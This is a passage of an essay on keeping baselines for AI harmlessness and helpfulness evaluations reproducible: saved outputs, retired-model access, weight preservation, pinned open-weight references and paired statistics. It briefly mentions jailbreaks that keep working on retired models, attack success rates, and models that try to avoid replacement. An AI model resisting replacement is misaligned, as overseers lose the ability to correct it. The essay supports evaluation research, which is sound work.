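Sarkar's study kept 293 raw outputs, which were enough to recalculate how much the models' answers varied and to find out how often they were correct, without sending another request. Sarkar writes that with only the summary tables, half the paper would be "unfalsifiable". The option to save raw outputs was added partway through the study, so one model's outputs are missing. A group should test that its program saves complete responses before the first real run.

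A research team should also keep a study's prompts and scoring rules on its own computers. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation platform and stored prompts to close on 30 November 2026, so anyone who had kept these files only there needed to copy them before that date.

The main limitation of stored answers is that they cover only the prompts sent before the model was retired. They don't show how the baseline would have answered a different follow-up question, so they can't be used to test attacks that adapt to each answer. Published prompts can also leak into the training data of later models. A group can reduce this leakage problem by collecting answers to extra prompts before the retirement date and keeping those prompts private. If it sends the baseline 1,000 extra harmful prompts and uses 200 a year, it will still have fresh prompts in the fifth year. Collecting several answers to each prompt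 would also show how much the baseline's answers varied.

With **continued restricted access**, researchers can run new prompts on a retired model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model on claude.ai, and others can request API access, which the company says it intends to grant liberally. The API is better for comparisons because the app adds its own system prompt.

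Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were attached to it, and made no similar promise for later models. It has since retired Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Researchers who had chosen one of those as their baseline could hardly have predicted that Anthropic would make the promise for Opus 3 but not for their model.

OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and refers them to its sales team. OpenAI (2026) explains that it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, restored it after paying users complained, and would withdraw it again on 13 February 2026. Like Altman's reversal over Codex, this shows that a provider can bring a model back when enough people ask, but a few researchers who need an unpopular snapshot have much less influence.

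The provider also decides who gets access and for what. It could reject a team that wants to test for an embarrassing failure, or forbid the kind of attack the team wants to try. An outside committee that judged applications by published rules would make researchers less dependent on the provider, though the provider would still have to run the model.

A team that gets access should check that the restored model behaves like the old one. If the original group saved ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the team can collect ten more per prompt and compare the two sets with Gao and colleagues' kernel test. The team should also check that the API still accepts the original settings. Anthropic's October 2026 API version rejects a temperature setting for every model, so repeating an old Opus 3 experiment at temperature 0.1 requires an earlier version.

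**Preserved weights** are of no use to outsiders until someone runs the model for them, but they keep the other possibilities open. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly and, from then on, those of models with significant internal use. It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists. Its stated reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to particular models, the safety risk of models that try to avoid replacement, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

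thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called this more than any other AI company had done. OpenAI's deprecation policy, for comparison, sets out notice periods but makes no promise about keeping weights. The case for preservation doesn't depend on the welfare of models. The same post quotes Simon Willison, who dismisses that argument as science fiction but is fully in favour of archiving the weights.

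The promise might end if Anthropic closed or another company bought it. thezvi suggests that Anthropic could commit to having others take over the weights in that case and keep them until they are safe to release. In the same discussion, another commentator, Janus, proposes that a trusted third party could run old models if Anthropic doesn't want to. A custodian that only stored the weights would protect them if the company ended. If the custodian also ran the models on request, researchers could make new comparisons while Anthropic still exists. That would be far more useful for baselines, but also more expensive and harder to secure.

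### Cost

Providers retire models mainly to free computing capacity. OpenAI (2023) gave this as a reason for ending its older completion models, and Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Keeping ten old models available would therefore cost about ten times as much as keeping one, even if hardly anyone used them.

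According to thezvi, keeping an old model available has two main costs. Engineers have to keep it compatible with systems that change around it, and servers have to be ready to run it. Starting a server for each request is slow, but leaving it on is expensive. thezvi doesn't know the amounts, and Anthropic's statements don't give any, but still thinks companies should keep their major models accessible, if necessary at a high price and with worse performance.

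Researchers can accept conditions that ordinary customers wouldn't. Most comparisons can wait a few weeks, so a provider could collect requests and run each old model for perhaps one week every three months. Each model would then need servers about 8% of the time, though the engineering work would stay much the same. The provider could also charge for access and offer only a few widely used baselines. Cost is a good reason not to keep every model available to everyone, but it is a much weaker objection to this kind of limited service.

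### Security

Many people responded to Anthropic's promise by asking it to publish the weights of its retired models. thezvi and Janus both think this is unreasonable because the weights would reveal trade secrets. A company also couldn't withdraw published weights if it later discovered a dangerous use for them.

Restricted access avoids both problems, since users see only the answers. But nobody updates the retired model's defences, so published jailbreaks will keep working on it. This is useful for studying harmlessness, because the old defences are part of what researchers want to measure. The danger is probably modest if the provider vets users, and it should shrink as newer open-weight models that are at least as capable become available for anyone to download.

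Third-party custody is harder to defend on security grounds. A second copy of the model gives thieves a second target, and a university or library is unlikely to protect it as well as the company does. The custodian could store an encrypted copy while someone else holds the key and releases it only if the company closes. That would guard against losing the model, but nobody could run that copy in the meantime.

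### Filters and serving software

Anthropic promised to preserve weights, but its statement doesn't mention the system prompts, filters or serving software around them. A model restored without these parts may differ from the product that researchers tested. How much this matters depends on the claim being checked. Fable 5's classifiers made almost no difference on general harmful requests, so the weights would probably be enough to repeat that test. But the classifiers were probably the main reason an attacker rarely got Fable 5 to complete hacking tasks, and the weights alone could not reproduce that result.

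A provider could save a copy of the whole system as it was on a given day, including the filters and the software that connects them. It already has all the parts, and the filters are usually much smaller than the model. Keeping the software working is harder, because it depends on particular chips and other programs that the provider will eventually replace. Filters also change while a model is in service, as Fable 5's biology classifier did, so an archive would need copies from before and after each major change.

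If the provider can restore only some of the parts, it should say which. A team could then repeat the tests that depend mainly on the weights and use stored answers for the rest. For Fable 5, the team could send new general requests to the restored model, but for hacking tasks it would have to rely on what researchers recorded while the classifiers were still running.

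## Using an open model as the fixed reference

Researchers can make a comparison less dependent on a provider's archive by also including an open-weight model that they store themselves. They can then use that model as the reference for a series of studies.

An open model's downloaded files fix its parameters, tokenizer and architecture, which together determine how probable each next token is after a given text, apart from rounding. The files don't fix the text the model receives, because the software wraps every prompt in a template and may add a system prompt. They also don't fix the sampling settings, numerical precision, serving software or chips, so the researchers have to choose and record these.

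Open weights also let researchers do things they can't do with a closed baseline. Miller and colleagues reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 in which researchers needed the weights to fine-tune models, examine their internals, continue their pre-training, compress them, combine them with other models, modify them in other ways or measure how they ran on particular hardware. Fine-tuning matters most here because a group with a new alignment method needs a model it can train, and the model it starts from can also be its reference. The study can't show how often researchers use open models simply as baselines, since it left out papers in which researchers only prompted the models.

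### Pinning the reference

The name of an open-weight model can be as ambiguous as a commercial alias. On Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights, requesting a model's "main" revision returns the newest one. A developer can also withdraw a model. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise recording the source and date of the download, and keeping a copy to share if the licence allows it.

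A more exact record includes a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one digit in the file changes the code, so two groups with the same code almost certainly have the same file. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) loaded all its open models from their main revisions but listed a snapshot hash for each, so readers can still get the same versions after an update.

| Item | What to record |
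|---|---|
| Model | Full name, revision hash, source and date of download |
| Weight files | A hash of each file, and where the group keeps its copy |
| Chat template | The template itself |
| System prompt | The exact text, or "none"; some templates insert one by default |
| Precision | 16 bits, or the quantization method and any calibration data |
| Software | The serving program's version, ideally with a saved copy of the whole installation |
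| Hardware and batch size | Type and number of chips; how many requests they process together |
| Sampling | Temperature, random seed, longest answer allowed |
| Outputs | Every request as the model received it, and every complete response |

The chat template adds the markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own answer should begin. Each model family learns its own markers in training. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested two community files of a DeepSeek programming model, both of which lacked a template. The software used a generic one instead, and in 28 of 30 answers the model invented further turns of the conversation. With the right template, the files' scores rose from 16 and 18 to 98 and 101 out of 164 programming tasks.

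Running the model on one's own machines removes most of the remaining variation. Patodiya repeated 225 requests on a second computer with the same type of graphics card and the same software and task order, and the answers matched character for character. The same model file can still produce different text on different chips, as some of the study's files did on Nvidia and Apple hardware.

A group with its own server can also control the batch size, the main source of variation in the Thinking Machines experiment. It can process one request at a time, which is slow but feasible for a few hundred prompts, or use software that keeps batch size from affecting the answers. If neither is practical, it can collect several answers to each prompt and report how much they vary. A group that uses a commercial host can't control the batch size, and the host may change what it serves.

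### Files that load but don't work

Two groups can have identical copies of a model file that doesn't work. Patodiya tested 305 files, nearly all quantized, from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven (2.3%) hardly worked at all, although higher-precision files of the same models did. Six of the seven solved none of the 164 programming tasks, and the other solved six.

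These files loaded normally and produced text at the usual speed. When prompted to write a one-line function that measures the length of a text, one produced "program9 demon1 bil mess(bil is sports Audi" and then repeated "program" until it reached the length limit.

The first version of the study attributed the failures to defective conversions. Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven files from the developers' original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the files had not been corrupted. They failed because whoever made them had rounded the weights without calibration, a step that runs the model on sample text to find which weights need the most careful rounding. With calibration, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved between 76 and 113 tasks at three of its four failing compression levels, up from zero. But the 1.5-billion-parameter version still worked after the same uncalibrated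 rounding, so the method alone doesn't predict which files will fail.

A file like this could badly distort an alignment study. Gibberish contains nothing harmful, so the reference's attack success rate would be close to zero. The reference would also lose almost every helpfulness comparison, making the new model seem far more helpful than it is.

All seven files came from models with at most four billion parameters, compressed to roughly two or three bits per weight. Using 16 bits avoids that failure but not all others. The 16-bit file of a small DeepSeek model solved 16 tasks, or 10%, while its developers had reported 65.2% on an easier version of the test with their own prompt. The file lacks a setting that specifies how the software should split text into tokens, but Patodiya couldn't establish that this caused the low score.

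Patodiya's quick test consists of 15 easy programming tasks and takes about 30 seconds per file. In a sample of 66 files that had passed it, none was non-functional. But the test wouldn't reveal a problem that affects only refusals. Before using a reference, a group should also reproduce one of the developer's published scores and read a few dozen answers to its own prompts.

### Open weights or open training

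The strongest open-weight models are too large for most university groups to run. The table gives the memory needed for each model's weights at 16 bits, or two bytes per parameter. The first three parameter counts come from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)*.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | Weights |
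| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | Weights |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 1,550 GB | Weights |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | Final weights, but no base model |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | Weights, data, code and checkpoints from every stage |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | 32 GB | The same |
| Olmicro, largest | 2.7 billion | 5 GB | Base model, code and checkpoints |

Even quantized to 4 bits, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 1,400 GB and need 18 graphics cards with 80 GB each. A group could rent it from a host, but would then give up control of the software. Olmo 3.1 fits on one 80 GB card if the conversations are short.

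Few developers publish how they trained their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are the best-known exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, training code, logs, intermediate checkpoints (versions saved during training) and final weights. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model trained on AMD chips. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, adds five small models meant for studying, on modest hardware, how language models learn. These five are base models, so they make poor references for chat until someone trains them to follow instructions.

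A fully open model need not be much weaker than others of its size. In its developers' own tests, the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 32B scored 96.2 on a mathematics test, against 95.4 for Qwen 3 32B, and 68.1 on an instruction-following test, against 37.3. It did worse on graduate-level science questions (57.5 against 67.3) and had a lower length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate (69.1% against 75.6%).

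Weights alone are enough for win rates, attack success rates and over-refusal. Three kinds of alignment question need more:

- **At which stage did a behaviour appear?** This requires checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety* uses several Olmo models saved after each stage: pre-training, training on example answers, training on preferences and the final version. A group could measure over-refusal at each of these points and see which stage raised it.
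- **Which training examples caused it?** This requires the data as well. In September 2026 Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour back to individual preference examples and tested targeted fixes.
- **Had the model already seen the test?** If so, a method can appear to work when it doesn't. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which models improved as much from meaningless rewards as from correct ones, possibly because the test questions had been in their training data. They therefore removed overlaps with the earlier training data from one of their reinforcement learning datasets, so that researchers could measure the effect of the method itself.

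A group that only wants a fixed point of comparison can use whichever of Qwen and Olmo is more convenient. If it expects to investigate later why its model differs from the reference, Olmo is the better choice, because nobody outside the company that makes Qwen can recover its training data.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones range from about three to ten months. They differ mainly in their definition of catching up, the tests used and the date of measurement.

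Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This rule is generous because an open model can count as having caught up while its estimated score is still lower. The lag grew to six months when the open model had to have the higher score.

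*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag will grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka's figure therefore describes a moment soon after a strong release, while Epoch AI's average also includes long waits between releases.

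The lag also depends on the subject and on whether the test is public or private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. One plausible reason is that developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on public tests. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low for this reason, and because closed labs don't always release their best models.

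These estimates don't measure alignment. A model six months behind the leaders in capability may refuse more or fewer harmless requests than they do. A reference also doesn't have to be among the best models. In tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, middling models were the most reliable references for telling other models apart.

The lag means that an open reference can't represent the products people use. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that closed models handled almost 80% of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter between May and September 2025. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to use open models, so closed models' share may be higher elsewhere.

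### Imitation, ageing and missing safeguards

Some open models were trained on the answers of closed ones, as Vicuna was on ChatGPT's. If the reference was trained on Claude's answers, a judge that favours Claude's style will tend to favour both models. The group then can't treat a win over the reference and a win over Claude as two independent results. The comparison with the reference is still repeatable, because the reference's weights don't change. Researchers can search the published training data of a model such as Olmo 3 for answers that came from other models. With most open-weight models, they have to rely on what the developer discloses.

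A fixed reference also becomes less useful as new models improve. If new models in 2029 each beat it on 95% of 400 prompts, only the remaining 20 or so can help show which is stronger. The group should add a newer reference well before that point and run both references on the same prompts in at least one study. The group can keep the old one to measure long-term progress.

The objection about safeguards is more serious for claims of equal harmlessness. An open model runs without the provider's filters, and its own training may be permissive. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, would help develop cyberattack software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. But it seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. Beating such a reference on harmful requests shows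 little about how a new model compares with a filtered commercial product.

For a claim about a method, the lack of filters is an advantage because the group compares one bare model with another. For a claim about complete systems, the group can put an open-weight filter in front of the reference, pin it in the same way, and report results with and without it. Michaelov and colleagues point out that if every component is open, researchers can also work out which one causes a behaviour.

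### Three models on the same prompts

The university group can get the benefits of both kinds of baseline by testing its new model alongside a pinned open reference and a dated commercial snapshot. For example, it could use Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7, with the same 400 harmful prompts as before.

1. The group fixes the prompts, the judge, the threshold for harm and the margin before it collects any answers.
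2. It sends 200 prompts on each of two days. Each prompt goes to all three models within the same hour, in random order.
3. One judge scores all 1,200 answers, mixed together and without the models' names. An open-weight judge from a fourth model family would be the safest choice.
4. The group saves everything, and does the same with 400 harmless prompts.

The new model gives 48 harmful answers (12%), Claude 44 (11%) and Olmo 80 (20%). These numbers are invented.

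Since every model answered the same prompts, the group can compare them prompt by prompt. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the first model gave a harmful answer, c the number on which only the second did, and n the number of prompts. The difference between the two rates and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

| Comparison | b | c | Difference | 95% interval |
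|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model minus Olmo | 14 | 46 | −8 points | −11.7 to −4.3 |
| New model minus Claude | 22 | 18 | +1 point | −2.1 to +4.1 |
| Claude minus Olmo | 14 | 50 | −9 points | −12.8 to −5.2 |

The new model is clearly less harmful than Olmo on these prompts. The results would show parity with Claude only if the allowed margin were more than 4.1 points, so they don't show it at a 2-point margin. If each model had answered a different set of 400 prompts, the first interval would have extended 5.1 points either way instead of 3.7. Using the same prompts narrows the interval because some prompts are hard for every model, and a prompt that both models fail doesn't affect the difference between them.

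For helpfulness, the judge compares the three possible pairs of answers directly, each in both orders. For 400 prompts, that is 2,400 judgments, which would cost about $0.60 to $10 at the prices Lushtaku and colleagues paid.

The reference also helps explain later changes. Suppose the group repeats the run in March and Claude's attack success rate has risen from 11% to 18%.

| Olmo in March | Claude in March | Most likely place to look |
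|---|---|---|
| Still about 20% | 18% | Anthropic's service |
| 27% | 18% | The judge or the group's scoring software |
| 27% | Still about 11% | The group's own setup for running Olmo |

If Olmo's answers are identical to December's but their scores have changed, the scoring must be the cause. This check works best at temperature zero with the same machine, software and batch size. Nobody can run it on Claude, because Claude's answers vary even when the endpoint hasn't changed. The table is only a first guide, because two things can change at once and a judge may become stricter about one model's style than another's.

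### After the snapshot retires

Once Anthropic retires Opus 4.7, researchers can still repeat the comparison with Olmo, provided the group has also published or kept its own model.

| Conclusion or task | After the retirement |
|---|---|
| The new model gave fewer harmful answers than Olmo | Anyone with both sets of weights can test it again |
| The difference from Olmo also holds on new prompts or attacks | Still testable |
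| The new model was one point worse than Claude on those two days | Still true as a record; others can rescore the saved answers but not collect new ones |
| A 2029 model is less harmful than Claude was | Testable on the 400 old prompts, with the saved answers |
| The same comparison on new prompts | Only an estimate, through Olmo |
| Claude's training, and not its filters, made it safer than Olmo | Never established, even before the retirement |

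The estimate through Olmo uses the odds of a harmful answer. In 2026 these were 44 to 356 (0.124) for Claude and 80 to 320 (0.25) for Olmo, so Claude's odds were 0.49 times Olmo's. Suppose a new set of prompts in 2029 is harder, and Olmo gives harmful answers to 32% of them, which is odds of 0.47. At the same ratio, Claude's odds would have been about 0.23, for an attack success rate of 19%. Sampling error in the 2026 results alone gives a range of about 15% to 24%, and error in the new measurement of Olmo would widen it.

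This calculation assumes that the harder prompts would have affected Claude as much as they affect Olmo. That is doubtful if the prompts use a new type of attack or cover subjects that would have triggered Anthropic's filters. The group could at least check whether the change in difficulty is similar across several open reference models of different strengths. It doesn't need to have chosen these models in 2026, because it can still run any open-weight model on both the old and new prompts.
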